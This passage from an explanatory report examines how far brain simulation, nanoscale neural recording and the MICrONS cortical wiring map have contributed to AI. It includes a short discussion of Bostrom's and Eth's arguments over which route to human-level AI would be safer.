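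In September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues reported in *CerebroSim* a simulation of 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The human brain has about as many neurons and an estimated 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses.

### Computing power or data

Computing power was a serious limit when Blue Brain began. In 2009 Markram said that each simulated neuron needed roughly the power of a laptop. Zanichelli and colleagues now estimate that simulating a mouse neuron and its synapses takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory and between 0.3 million and 4 million FLOP/s, depending on whether the neuron is modelled as a single point or as five compartments. For the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain, this gives the 0.1 petaFLOP/s (10¹⁴ FLOP/s) and 1 to 2 terabytes mentioned earlier.

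More detailed simulations take far more computation. Feng and colleagues give the mouse simulation's estimated speed as 7.31 petaFLOP/s. If each simulated second took 32 seconds to run, it required about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 2.6 × 10¹⁰ per neuron. The per-neuron figure is more than 6,000 times the estimate for a neuron with five compartments.

Even the largest machines spend most of their time moving data. Feng and colleagues' simulation ran at 24.4 petaFLOP/s, about 1% of its processors' theoretical peak. A typical spike message was 357 bytes long, while network links work best with messages of several kilobytes. Memory has also grown more slowly than speed. In Zanichelli and colleagues' comparison, El Capitan, an American supercomputer from 2024, is about 42,000 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory.

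Still, a faster computer would not have shown any of these teams how a brain is wired. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into 19,968 small blocks and used MRI scans to estimate how many neurons each block contains and how strongly the blocks connect. Even if they had measured every pair of blocks separately, they would have had only about 400 million numbers to determine 100 trillion synapses, or one number for every 250,000 synapses. Their program chose the individual synapses at random.

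One of the team's methods for saving memory is to generate the same random synapse again whenever a spike has to pass through it, instead of storing it. In tests on a small part of the model, this and a more compact index together cut memory use by 78%. The method works only because the model's wiring is random. A real person's synapses would have to stay in memory, because no short formula can reproduce them.

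Smaller models of the human brain have the same problem. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes a 2024 model with 3.5 million neurons and 43 billion synapses. Its makers filled gaps in the human data with patterns from other species, and they had to strengthen the connections between cortical areas before the model's activity resembled recordings from people at rest.

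The Fudan team adjusted its model to match one person's brain scans. Across the cortex, the correlation between the simulated and real signals reached 0.75. But a scan averages the activity of huge numbers of neurons, so many different circuits could match it equally well.

Learning is missing from these simulations for similar reasons. Feng and colleagues kept every synapse fixed because biologists do not know enough to specify how synapses change across the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave long-term changes out of their hardware estimates, so a simulated mouse brain running on 0.1 petaFLOP/s could not form new memories.

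Lack of data therefore now limits simulations more than lack of computing power, although better data would also increase the demand for computing. Arkhipov said that his team needed "much more data than currently available" to add learning, chemical signals and detailed senses. Even without that data, researchers can use a large simulation to test guesses about the missing parts. Models based on the fruit fly's connectome avoid part of the problem because they start from real wiring.

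### What reached AI

No leading AI system uses the tissue simulations from either project, and the simulations probably contained little that AI developers could have used. Most had fixed synapses and performed no task, so they offered no learned skills to copy and no new method for learning any.

The Human Brain Project contributed more through hardware, by funding work on SpiNNaker2, a chip developed in Dresden and Manchester that is the basis of Sparxity's first product. The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024) lists "remarkable advances in neuromorphic computing" among the project's achievements. But leading AI companies still train their models on other chips.

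Methods have also moved from AI to brain simulation. Some modellers now fit detailed neuron models to recordings by gradient descent, much as AI developers train neural networks, and the Fudan team ran its human-scale model on 14,012 graphics chips.

The clearest contribution to AI came from Eliasmith's group. In 2018 he and Aaron Voelker worked out how a group of spiking neurons could keep a running record of recent input. A year later, they and Ivana Kajić turned the mathematics into a component for ordinary neural networks, the Legendre memory unit. In 2020 Albert Gu and colleagues at Stanford showed that it was a special case of a more general method, which they developed into state-space models such as Mamba. Some language models now combine such layers with a transformer's attention to reduce the memory needed for long texts. Voelker and Eliasmith started from a question about what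 neurons might compute, and most of their mathematics came from control theory, so detailed simulation of tissue contributed almost nothing to this success.

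## Nanorobots and nanoscale probes for recording the brain

Large brain simulations lack data on individual synapses. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed collecting it with nanorobots the size of blood cells, which he expected engineers to build during the 2020s. Billions of them would travel through the capillaries, the brain's finest blood vessels, and together pass close to every neuron and synapse in a living person. They would record data and transmit it wirelessly.

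Neuroscientists would use these scans to work out how each brain region works, and programmers would reuse the principles. Kurzweil thought computers would be fast enough by about 2020 and that a machine would match human intelligence by 2029. He also expected ordinary brain scanners to keep improving, so the plan did not depend on nanorobots alone.

Kurzweil based his dates on trends. In 2000 he estimated that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per decade in each dimension, and that nanorobots would be feasible within thirty years. Three decades at that rate would shrink a device 1.4 millimetres across to the size of a red blood cell. But a nanorobot needs a power source, sensors and a transmitter, and a trend in size does not show that these would work at that scale. Kurzweil expected the robots to be built by molecular manufacturing, which nobody has achieved.

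In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil kept his date for AI but moved the nanorobots later. According to DT Next's *A.I. Will Fix the World. The Catch?*, he promises AI that is better than all humans at every human skill by 2029, and nanorobots in our capillaries in the 2030s. He also changed the nanorobots' main purpose, saying in an interview in Engadget's *Hitting the Books* that their most important application would be to connect the brain's cortex to an artificial one in the cloud. On this timetable, human-level AI arrives before the nanorobots that were supposed to reveal how to design it. His 2029 date could still turn out right, but that would no longer be evidence for the route he described in 2005.

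### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded the Allen Institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's forecast in *MIT Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these likely by 2045.

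They doubted that scientists would understand the brain in time, mainly because of what they called the complexity brake. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes them as writing that the further scientists go in understanding a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job, unlike the billions of identical transistors in a computer. Understanding would therefore not keep pace with faster instruments, because every discovery would add to what remained to be explained.

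Kurzweil replied that same month that the brain cannot be that complicated. He argued that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, perhaps half of which describes the brain. Twenty-five million bytes is only one bit for every 500,000 synapses, so the genome cannot specify each circuit separately, and much of the brain must consist of repeating patterns.

His reply gives good reason to think that the brain's principles are limited in number, and brain-inspired AI would need only those principles. But short instructions can be hard to decipher, as Cotra pointed out. They also leave out everything a brain acquires through experience, which an emulation would have to include. Neuroscientists have continued to find more variety than they expected. A 2023 catalogue of cells in the mouse brain lists about 5,300 types.

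The writer Lincoln Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. That is also the hope behind whole brain emulation, and it depends on whether a scan can capture enough detail. AI developers have instead built systems from scratch, and they have gone much further than Allen and Greaves expected without having to overcome the complexity brake.

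### The BRAIN Initiative

In 2012 the chemist Paul Alivisatos and five colleagues proposed a Brain Activity Map, a project to record every spike from every neuron in a circuit. In *Nanotools for Neuroscience and Brain Activity Mapping*, Alivisatos, Andrews and a larger group of colleagues explained why the project would need nanotechnology. They argued that circuits work through the joint activity of thousands of neurons, so recording a few at a time could never explain them. They compared that approach to studying a building by analysing the molecules in its bricks.

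Recording more neurons also reveals disproportionately more connections. If each neuron has a 10% chance of sending signals to any other, a recording of 100 neurons includes about 990 connections, while a recording of 1,000 includes about 99,900.

Alivisatos and colleagues reasoned that tools for studying brains must ultimately work at the nanoscale because brains function at that scale. They imagined "smart" devices inside the brain that would report on circuits wirelessly. The reasoning holds for the chemistry of a synapse but not for spikes, which an electrode can detect from many micrometres away.

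In April 2013, President Obama announced the US BRAIN Initiative, which grew out of this proposal. Its budget at the National Institutes of Health, its largest funder, fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million by 2025. The Initiative paid for many kinds of research besides nanotechnology, including the 2023 catalogue of mouse cells.

Dean, Ahanonu and colleagues (2013), in *On the Technology Prospects and Investment Opportunities for Scalable Neuroscience*, forecast when each new instrument would arrive and put nanoscale recorders five to ten years away. They thought manufacturers could fit about 10,000 transistors on a chip roughly the size of a cell within about five years. They expected more trouble with toxic materials, power and, above all, getting the data out of the brain, because known methods using radio or light would not work for billions of devices. No working nanoscale recorder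 of this kind existed by 2023, the end of the forecast period.

### Limits from heat, space and bandwidth

Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013), in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, calculated what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse brain a thousand times a second. The 18 authors included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Heat turned out to be one of the most severe limits:

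1. A mouse brain has about 75 million neurons. One bit per neuron per millisecond makes 7.5 × 10¹⁰ bits a second, which Marblestone and colleagues rounded up to 10¹¹.
2. Brain tissue can warm by about 2°C for some hours without severe damage. The flow of blood carries away the extra heat at a rate of *P = ρCfmΔT*, where *ρ* is the density of blood, *C* is the heat it absorbs per gram for each degree, *f* is the blood flow per gram of brain, *m* is the brain's mass and *ΔT* is the warming.
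3. With their figures, *ρCf* is about 0.038 watts per gram for each degree. A mouse brain weighs half a gram, so devices inside it can give off 0.038 × 0.5 × 2, or about 0.04 watts.
4. Dividing 0.04 watts by 10¹¹ bits a second leaves 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules to detect, process and transmit each bit.

Wireless chips in 2013 used more than 10⁻¹¹ joules to process and transmit one bit. Amplifiers for the whole brain would alone give off about half a watt, over twelve times the limit. Two-photon microscopy, which uses pulses of infrared laser light to make neurons glow, would deliver at least 10 watts.

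Marblestone and colleagues concluded that electronics had to become 100 to 1,000 times more efficient. A far larger improvement is physically possible, since the Landauer limit is about a hundred million times lower than the energy available for each bit. But if implants had improved at the recent pace of computer processors, whose energy efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years, they would have become only 28 times more efficient between 2013 and 2026.

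The calculation is approximate. Neurons that spike five times a second produce predictable data, which a device could compress about twentyfold. But one bit per millisecond may be too little to separate spikes from noise.

The same heat limit applies to Kurzweil's nanorobots. For a human brain, which weighs over a kilogram, the limit is roughly 90 watts. Ten billion nanorobots could use about 9 nanowatts each, close to the 10 nanowatts that Dean and colleagues set as a maximum for a cell-sized device. Wirelessly powered chips in 2013 typically needed a thousand times as much power.

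It is also unclear how a nanorobot in a capillary would examine synapses. Capillaries in the brain are about 73 micrometres apart, and cortex has about one synapse per cubic micrometre. A cube of tissue 73 micrometres on a side therefore contains nearly 400,000 synapses. A robot inside the vessel could detect electrical signals from nearby neurons, but nobody has shown how it could map all those synapses through the vessel wall. Robots that stopped to take measurements might block blood flow and cause a stroke.

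Space is less of a problem for ordinary electrodes. Marblestone and colleagues assumed that instruments could displace 1% of the brain, which they admitted was a guess. Software can separate the spikes of perhaps ten neurons at one electrode, so a mouse brain would need 7.5 million electrodes. If each had its own four-millimetre wire, the wires could be 400 nanometres wide within the 1% limit. Chip factories can make much thinner wires, but inserting millions of them without tearing tissue would be very hard. *Emerging Penetrating Neural Electrodes* notes that mechanical supports and connections, not recording sites, take up most of an implant's volume.

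Radio transmitters must be about a wavelength apart to send data independently, which limits their use as a replacement for wires. At 10 gigahertz the wavelength is about three centimetres, longer than a mouse's brain, so thousands of radio implants would share one channel. Marblestone and colleagues thought infrared light or ultrasound could work instead. At 10 megahertz, ultrasound has a wavelength of only 0.15 millimetres in tissue.

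### Neural dust

Some of the same researchers designed an ultrasound implant called neural dust. Seo, Carmena and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Dust*, proposed scattering thousands of sensors, each 10 to 100 micrometres across, through the cortex. It would work like this:

1. A transmitter under the skull sends ultrasound into the brain.
2. A crystal in each sensor converts the vibration into electricity.
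3. When a nearby neuron spikes, its voltage changes how the crystal reflects the sound.
4. The transmitter picks up the echoes, and a computer works out which sensors detected spikes.

They calculate that a 100-micrometre sensor two millimetres deep in the brain would receive about 500 microwatts by ultrasound and 40 trillionths of a watt by radio. Part of the difference arises because safety rules allow up to 72 times more power for ultrasound. Most of the rest arises because tissue absorbs little ultrasound and such a small antenna picks up radio waves poorly.

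As the sensors get smaller, the two points where each one measures voltage get closer together, so the signal becomes weaker and the amplifier needs more power to distinguish it from noise. A smaller crystal also collects less power.

In 2016 the Berkeley team tested a device in rats, but it was 3 millimetres long and sat outside the brain, on a nerve and a muscle. *StimDust* (Piech, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes a later device that was also millimetres in size and stimulated nerves instead of recording from them. Both implants were about the size at which Kurzweil's thirty years of shrinking would have started.

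In 2025, researchers at Cornell University reported a smaller implant, about 300 micrometres long and 70 wide, that draws power from a laser and sends out its data as infrared pulses. It recorded from the brains of mice for more than a year. The device is still hundreds of times longer than a typical synapse.

### How many neurons researchers can record

Recording has improved a great deal without nanorobots. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that its effective data rate, which depends on the number of neurons and how often each is sampled, has risen about a hundredfold since 2008. They give these figures for the main methods:

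| Method | Around 2008 | By 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | A few hundred neurons | Several thousand |
| Calcium imaging | A few thousand | About a million in mouse cortex, and nearly all of a larval zebrafish brain |
| Voltage imaging | Hundreds | Tens of thousands |

The best-known new electrode is Neuropixels, a one-centimetre silicon needle introduced in 2017. It can record from 384 of its 960 sites at a time. This advance came from conventional chipmaking, using a 130-nanometre process that is slightly too coarse to count as nanotechnology.

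In calcium imaging, researchers give neurons a gene for a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does during a spike. A microscope can record many cells this way at once. But the calcium takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to clear, while a spike lasts one or two milliseconds, so rapid spikes blur together. When a group at Rockefeller University recorded a million mouse neurons in 2021, it sampled each about twice a second. Marblestone's target for a mouse requires 75 times as many neurons, but about 37,500 times as many samples per second in total. Voltage imaging is fast enough to show single spikes, but it covers fewer cells.

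No method has recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal, even a worm. Recordings from freely moving animals are still limited, and researchers can monitor only a few places at a time for the chemicals that adjust neurons.

In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once with electrodes had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1950s. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, give newer doubling times of 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for imaging. Starting in 2025 from 4,000 neurons by electrode and a million by imaging, these rates lead to very different dates:

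| Method and doubling time | All 75 million neurons in a mouse | All 86 billion in a human |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, 7.4 years | 2130 | 2205 |
| Electrodes, 5.2 years | 2099 | 2152 |
| Imaging, 1.6 years | 2035 | 2051 |

*Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) estimates that whole-brain recording in mice is between two decades and a century away.

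The dates for imaging are almost certainly too early. Brain tissue scatters visible light within a few hundred micrometres, and infrared reaches only a millimetre or two, so microscopes have mostly recorded the neurons that are easiest to see. The imaging trend also measures only the number of neurons recorded, not the speed or accuracy of the recording. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) notes that "recording from *N* neurons" has come to mean different things. Electrodes capture individual spikes, but even the faster of their two trends would not reach a whole human brain until the middle of the next century. Neither trend supports Kurzweil's dates for scanning.

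Scientists might not need to record every neuron to discover how a brain works. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) reports that a small number of shared patterns accounts for most of the activity in many recordings. If so, recording more neurons while an animal does the same simple task adds little, and giving it more complicated tasks would be more useful. This finding is encouraging for brain-inspired AI, but an emulation would also have to reproduce what makes each neuron different.

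AI developers have trained leading models on text, images and computer code without needing a finished Brain Activity Map or a working nanorobot.

### Whether emulation needs probes in living synapses

Eth, who had worked on the 2013 forecast with Dean, gave the fullest argument that nanoscale probes matter for AI. In his map of technologies, all three routes to human-level AI need hardware. AI built from scratch also needs AI research, brain-inspired AI needs neuroscience, and brain emulation needs both neuroscience and nanoscale probes. Nanotechnology contributes to the hardware and the probes. The map also includes feedback loops, because better computers and AI programs help researchers design nanomaterials and analyse brains.

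Eth thought emulation needed probes because so much happens inside neurons. They compute in their branches, cell bodies and output fibres. They use about 10 common chemical messengers and 200 less common ones, some of which spread through the surrounding fluid without crossing a synapse. Synapses process signals as well as passing them on, and glia influence them. He wrote that most of these discoveries had surprised scientists, so they should expect more surprises.

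Electron microscopes show only dead tissue, MRI scans are too coarse, and a fine electrode attached to one cell cannot record a whole circuit. Experiments on cells in a dish may be misleading because cells can behave differently outside the body. Eth concluded that only nanoscale probes in a living brain could supply the missing information.

Sandberg and Bostrom had instead proposed combining scans of dead brains with laboratory experiments on neurons. Modellers would choose the next experiments based on where the resulting model failed. If cells that look alike under a microscope also behave alike, researchers would not have to measure each one in a living brain.

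Eth's list of complications is persuasive, but he did not show which of them matter for an emulation or that the probes could work. The human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, so with a probe in every synapse, the 90-watt heat limit would allow each probe less than a trillionth of a watt. Putting probes in a small sample of synapses would be more realistic. Modellers could use them to learn general rules and then apply the rules to a map of dead tissue, which is fairly close to Sandberg and Bostrom's method.

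Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings to cover only a small part of a mammal's brain for the foreseeable future, so modellers will have to infer what neurons do from their structure and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably. Some new microscopes help because they can label proteins while tracing the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues also point out that passive recordings, however complete, often fit many different models. To choose between them, researchers need to switch particular neurons on or off and observe the effect. A probe that only recorded, even from inside a synapse, would have the same weakness.

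### The argument over which route should come first

Eth also argued for the probes on safety grounds, starting from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom considered brain-inspired AI the most dangerous of the three routes, because it would be messier than AI built from scratch and would lack the compassion and other human values that an emulated person would keep. He worried that research meant for emulation would produce brain-inspired AI first, so it might be better to promote AI built from scratch even if emulation were safer.

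Bostrom also reasoned that if emulation came first, people would face two dangerous transitions instead of one, because AI built from scratch would still eventually become the most powerful kind.

Eth replied that the first transition could make the second safer. People would probably choose to emulate someone intelligent and ethical, and psychologists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people. Emulated researchers could think much faster than biological ones and work on the safety of later AI. Emulations would also be hard to improve quickly, so others would have time to stop a dangerous one. Eth acknowledged a serious complication from the economist Robin Hanson, who expected employers to copy the most profitable workers. Competition might then select for productivity over ethics.

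The probes would help emulation more than brain-inspired AI, because emulation needs more detail. They would also help brain-inspired AI overtake AI built from scratch, which Eth considered a bad outcome. He thought the first effect would usually be larger, because emulation and brain-inspired AI were likely to be achieved at about the same time.

Suppose AI built from scratch would arrive in 2040, brain-inspired AI in 2060 and emulation in 2062. If probes brought brain-inspired AI forward by three years and emulation by six, emulation would arrive in 2056 and brain-inspired AI in 2057. Emulation would now come first of the two, but still 16 years after AI built from scratch.

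But in this example, AI built from scratch comes first whether or not anyone builds the probes. The probes affect which kind of AI comes first only if progress on building AI from scratch stalls for a long time, and since 2017 that route has pulled much further ahead. Eth also thought it would be extremely hard to specify values such as fairness for a machine, although he mentioned that AI might learn them from human feedback. Developers now train language models partly in that way and have not had to write out a definition of fairness first, but it is uncertain how well this will work for more capable systems.

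Mineault and colleagues have since suggested using neuroscience for AI safety without waiting for an emulation. They would copy selected traits of the brain, such as its resistance to misleading images, or use recordings of brain activity to adjust existing AI models. They say many of these proposals are at an early stage, and they think solving the problem with detailed brain simulations is likely to take many years.

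## The MICrONS map of mouse cortex and its aim of better machine learning

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a programme called Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) to improve AI using detailed brain data gathered with existing instruments. Researchers planned to map a cubic millimetre of cortex, work out how the tissue computes, and use what they learned to design better algorithms. MICrONS is an unusually direct test of the strong claim because IARPA announced in advance what the neuroscience was supposed to do for AI.

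### What IARPA asked for

IARPA published its call for proposals in January 2015. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA is soliciting proposals for Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) research* reproduces part of the text, in which IARPA called the best algorithms of the time brittle and bad at generalising. Brains cope with noise and can extrapolate from one example to a whole class. IARPA recognised that leading algorithms already somewhat resembled the brain's architecture, and presumed that they fell short because they differed from it in the details.

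IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)*, a page archived in 2020, describes a program that aims to "revolutionize machine learning by reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain". The page also gives a practical target for the new algorithms, which should recognise objects in images about as well as people do, even after few training examples or when an object looks quite different from those examples.

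The programme cost $100 million, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*. The Allen Institute's *Largest reconstruction of connections between cortical brain cells ever created* (2016) announced an $18.7 million contract for work with Baylor College of Medicine and Princeton University. These three institutions produced the mouse map. Tai Sing Lee's team at Carnegie Mellon University had another $12 million over five years, Spice reported for the university.

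### From a living mouse to a wiring map

Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, describe how they made the map from a single mouse:

1. In March 2018, researchers at Baylor fixed the mouse's head in place above a treadmill and showed it videos. Its excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to spike, produced the glowing protein used in calcium imaging.
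2. In 14 sessions of about 84 minutes, the mouse watched film clips, sports footage, computer-generated scenes and moving patterns. A microscope recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons in the primary visual cortex, where the cortex begins to process images, and in three neighbouring areas.
3. At the Allen Institute, a machine cut the same tissue into 27,972 slices about 40 nanometres thick. People watched it in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if it began to lose slices.
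4. Five electron microscopes photographed nearly all the slices over six months, producing two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of images.
5. At Princeton, convolutional networks aligned the images, traced the cells from slice to slice and marked the synapses.
6. Proofreaders joined fragments that the software had wrongly separated and split cells that it had wrongly merged.
7. Experts used the positions of cell bodies and blood vessels to match 15,439 neurons in the map with their recordings.

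The map contains 524 million synapses and more than 200,000 cells, about 100,000 of them neurons by IARPA's count. When people checked samples by hand, they found that 96% of the synapses the software had marked were real, and that it had marked 89% of the real synapses.

The software traced the branches on which neurons receive signals very well, but often lost the thin output fibres. By September 2024, people and programs had made more than a million corrections, but only 1,433 neurons had corrected output fibres, and some of those were still incomplete. That is less than 2% of the 84,035 neurons the team had separated from one another in the larger of the map's two parts. One fibre needs 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 a week. At 500 corrections per fibre and 500 a week, the rest of that part would take one person about 1,600 years. Better software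 should greatly reduce this time, and programs had already made more than 164,000 of the corrections.

In 1979 Francis Crick gave a wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain, with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of an impossible request. Bae and colleagues call their version of this map a "first draft". They did not record the activity of inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to spike, and their method could not separate individual spikes.

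### A network that predicts the mouse's neurons

The researchers had to kill the mouse to map its cortex, so they could not show it more films. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict how each recorded neuron would have responded to them.

The network has four parts. One uses eye tracking to work out what the mouse saw from its position. Another converts running speed and pupil size into a measure of the mouse's state. The core, a large central part, combines this information and detects patterns of shape and movement. The last part gives each neuron a location in the image and 512 weights, which determine how strongly each pattern drives the neuron.

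Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight other mice. They then kept the core fixed and fitted only the other parts to the MICrONS mouse. The approach came from AI, where developers train one general model on a lot of data and adapt it to new tasks.

To measure accuracy, they correlated the predictions with recorded responses to films that they had left out of training. Neurons are noisy, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. They therefore divided the result by an estimate of the highest correlation possible, for which Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, give the formula

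*ceiling* = √[(*NA* − *B*) / ((*N* − 1)*A*)]

*N* is the number of times the mouse saw the same clip, *A* is the variance over time of the neuron's average response, and *B* is the average variance of its response in a single showing. If the neuron responds identically every time, *A* equals *B* and the ceiling is 1. If its responses are unrelated from one showing to the next, averaging reduces *A* to *B/N* and the ceiling is 0. A raw correlation of 0.42 with a ceiling of 0.6 gives a score of 0.7.

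The model's score for the median neuron in each MICrONS session was between 0.58 and 0.76, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for networks trained on that session alone. Squaring the scores suggests that the model accounts for between a third and somewhat more than half of the repeatable variation in a typical neuron. On data from an earlier study, the same design was 25% to 46% more accurate than the previous best model.

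The model also predicted responses to kinds of images it had not been trained on. After 16 minutes of film from a new mouse, it scored above 0.55 on drifting striped patches. Networks trained on one mouse needed more than an hour of film to do as well.

The model is a very good tool for neuroscientists, but it does not explain how the cortex works, which is what IARPA wanted to know. Ding and colleagues, who relied on the model, treat it as a "black box". Wang and colleagues also found that most of the improvement came from having much more training data, and AI developers had already learned that more data helps. The model covers only part of the visual system of a mouse passively watching a screen.

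### Which neurons connect

Ding and colleagues used the model to test an old idea, that neurons with similar responses tend to connect. They started with 148 neurons whose output fibres proofreaders had corrected, and found 4,811 recorded neurons that they connected to. For each of the 148, they compared three groups: the neurons it connected to, neurons that came within five micrometres of its output fibre without forming a synapse, and neurons in the same area that never came that close.

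The connected neurons responded most like the starting neuron, followed by those that had only come close to it and then the third group. This held within and between areas of the visual cortex, including for connections that run back towards the primary visual cortex. Output fibres tended to travel near neurons that responded best to similar patterns and to nearby parts of the scene. Once two neurons were close together, a synapse was more likely if they responded best to similar patterns, but generally no more likely if they responded to the same part of the scene.

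The effect is small. Similarity had a correlation of 0.032 with synapse size, so it accounts for about a thousandth of the variation. The pairwise similarity rule is also incomplete, because neurons that received signals from the same cell were usually more alike than it predicts.

Ding and colleagues then trained an ordinary artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images. The network was recurrent, meaning that its units also sent signals to one another, and it began without the rule. By the end of training, similar units had become more strongly connected, to about the same degree as in the mouse. Removing these connections reduced the network's accuracy more than removing random connections of the same strength.

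This gives neuroscientists good evidence that the rule is useful, but it is rather discouraging for AI. The networks learned the rule through standard training, without mouse data, so engineers have little reason to build it in.

A team led by Nuno Maçarico da Costa at the Allen Institute traced the inhibitory neurons in a column of 1,352 cells and found that they choose their targets selectively. The Transmitter's *Inhibitory cells work in concert to orchestrate neuronal activity in mouse brain* explains that these neurons connect to particular types of excitatory neuron, and that very different inhibitory neurons can target the same types. Reimann, Egas Santander and colleagues (2024), who worked on the Blue Brain Project, also found targeted inhibition in the MICrONS data. Their paper, *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome*, points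 out that scientists have often treated inhibition as dampening whatever is nearby.

Artificial networks have no direct counterpart to this arrangement, since the same unit can excite some units and inhibit others. The arrangement is therefore more likely to suggest something new than the rule about similar neurons. But a wiring diagram cannot show whether adopting it would improve an artificial network.

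### A gain in image recognition

The programme's neuroscientists measurably improved machine learning, but they used recordings of neural activity rather than the wiring map. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) tried to make an image-recognition network represent pictures as a mouse does. Two of them, Matthias Bethge and Fabian Sinz, led groups that BCCN Tübingen's *Machine Intelligence From Cortical Networks (MICrONS)* lists as part of the programme.

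They showed mice thousands of photographs and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex. A predictive model removed much of the noise. For each pair of photographs, they then calculated how similar the mouse's responses were, on a scale from −1 to 1, and penalised the artificial network for disagreeing:

*loss = task error + α*[arctanh(*S*ₙₑₜ) − arctanh(*S*ₘₒᵤₛₑ)]²

*S*ₙₑₜ and *S*ₘₒᵤₛₑ are the network's and the mouse's similarities for a pair, *α* sets the strength of the penalty, and arctanh magnifies differences near the ends of the scale. If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty before multiplying by *α* is (1.10 − 0.20)², or about 0.8.

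Li and colleagues tested the network on small greyscale pictures from ten categories. With the heaviest noise they used, it classified about 50% correctly, compared with about 20% for a network trained without the penalty. It did slightly worse than that network on clean pictures. Similarities from another artificial network helped less, as did shuffled similarities from the mouse.

IARPA says that in mid-2019 MICrONS produced the first proof of concept that an algorithm informed by the brain "can outperform the state of the art". IARPA does not identify the algorithm or the test on its page, so the claim may or may not refer to this work. By the end of the programme, IARPA reported algorithms with "improved robustness to noise", which is useful but far less than the human-like recognition from a few examples that it had asked for.

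Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, then showed that the gain did not require mouse data. They noticed that the similarities in Li and colleagues' method had a correlation of 0.83 with a simple comparison of the pictures' pixels. So they replaced the mouse's similarity with 1 if the pixel similarity was above a threshold, usually 0.8, −1 if it was below the negative of that threshold, and 0 otherwise.

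With this substitute, the network resisted random noise about as well as the one trained on mouse data. It also did as well against an attack that searches for the smallest change that makes a network misclassify a picture. Both networks failed against another attack, which alters a picture step by step to reduce the network's confidence. Networks that other researchers had trained specifically to resist distorted or misleading pictures did better than the network that used the pixel method.

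If a few lines of arithmetic can replace the neural recordings, engineers could have obtained most of what the recordings contributed more easily. Attias and colleagues see their result as a success for ideas from the brain, and they did start from Li and colleagues' method, without which the pixel version might not have occurred to anyone. Activity in the primary visual cortex stays fairly close to the raw image, so recordings from later visual areas might be harder to replace.

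### Whether a better map would help

The papers by Bae, Wang, Ding and their colleagues report uses within neuroscience, and none offers a better algorithm for AI. This may be because it is too early. Most output fibres in the map still need correcting, and the US National Institutes of Health now funds a project that lets scientists request corrections to the parts they want to study. Zanichelli and colleagues also observe that data combining wiring and activity from the same animal are exceptionally rare. Wang and colleagues hope that models of more brain areas, in animals that move freely, will help decipher "the algorithms that underpin natural intelligence".

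The map shows one brain at one moment, a limitation that more corrections will not fix. To find the cortex's learning rules, as IARPA wanted, researchers need to see synapses change. Ding and colleagues found that synapses between similar neurons are slightly larger, as they would be if neurons that are active together strengthen their connections. But their artificial network developed much the same wiring through a quite different learning method, so researchers cannot tell from the wiring which rule the mouse used.

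IARPA's other assumption, that algorithms were brittle because they lacked the brain's details, has held up badly. In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images. It could recognise many kinds of object from a written description without further training, and it handled sketches and unusual views much better than earlier networks had. IARPA had hoped to achieve this with sparse data, and that part of the problem remains. It was reasonable to look to the brain for a solution, but a mistake to expect a detailed map of the cortex to reveal one within a few years.

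So far, MICrONS has gained more from machine learning than it has contributed to the field. Neural networks aligned the images, traced the cells and predicted the recordings. Researchers also used the programme's tracing and proofreading tools to complete a map of an entire adult fruit fly brain.

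## From the fruit fly's wiring diagram to whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would use a complete wiring diagram to copy a brain without first explaining how it works. The fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, has more neurons than any other animal with a complete wiring diagram, so it has become the main test case for how much behaviour a model can reproduce from wiring alone.

### Scan, interpret, simulate

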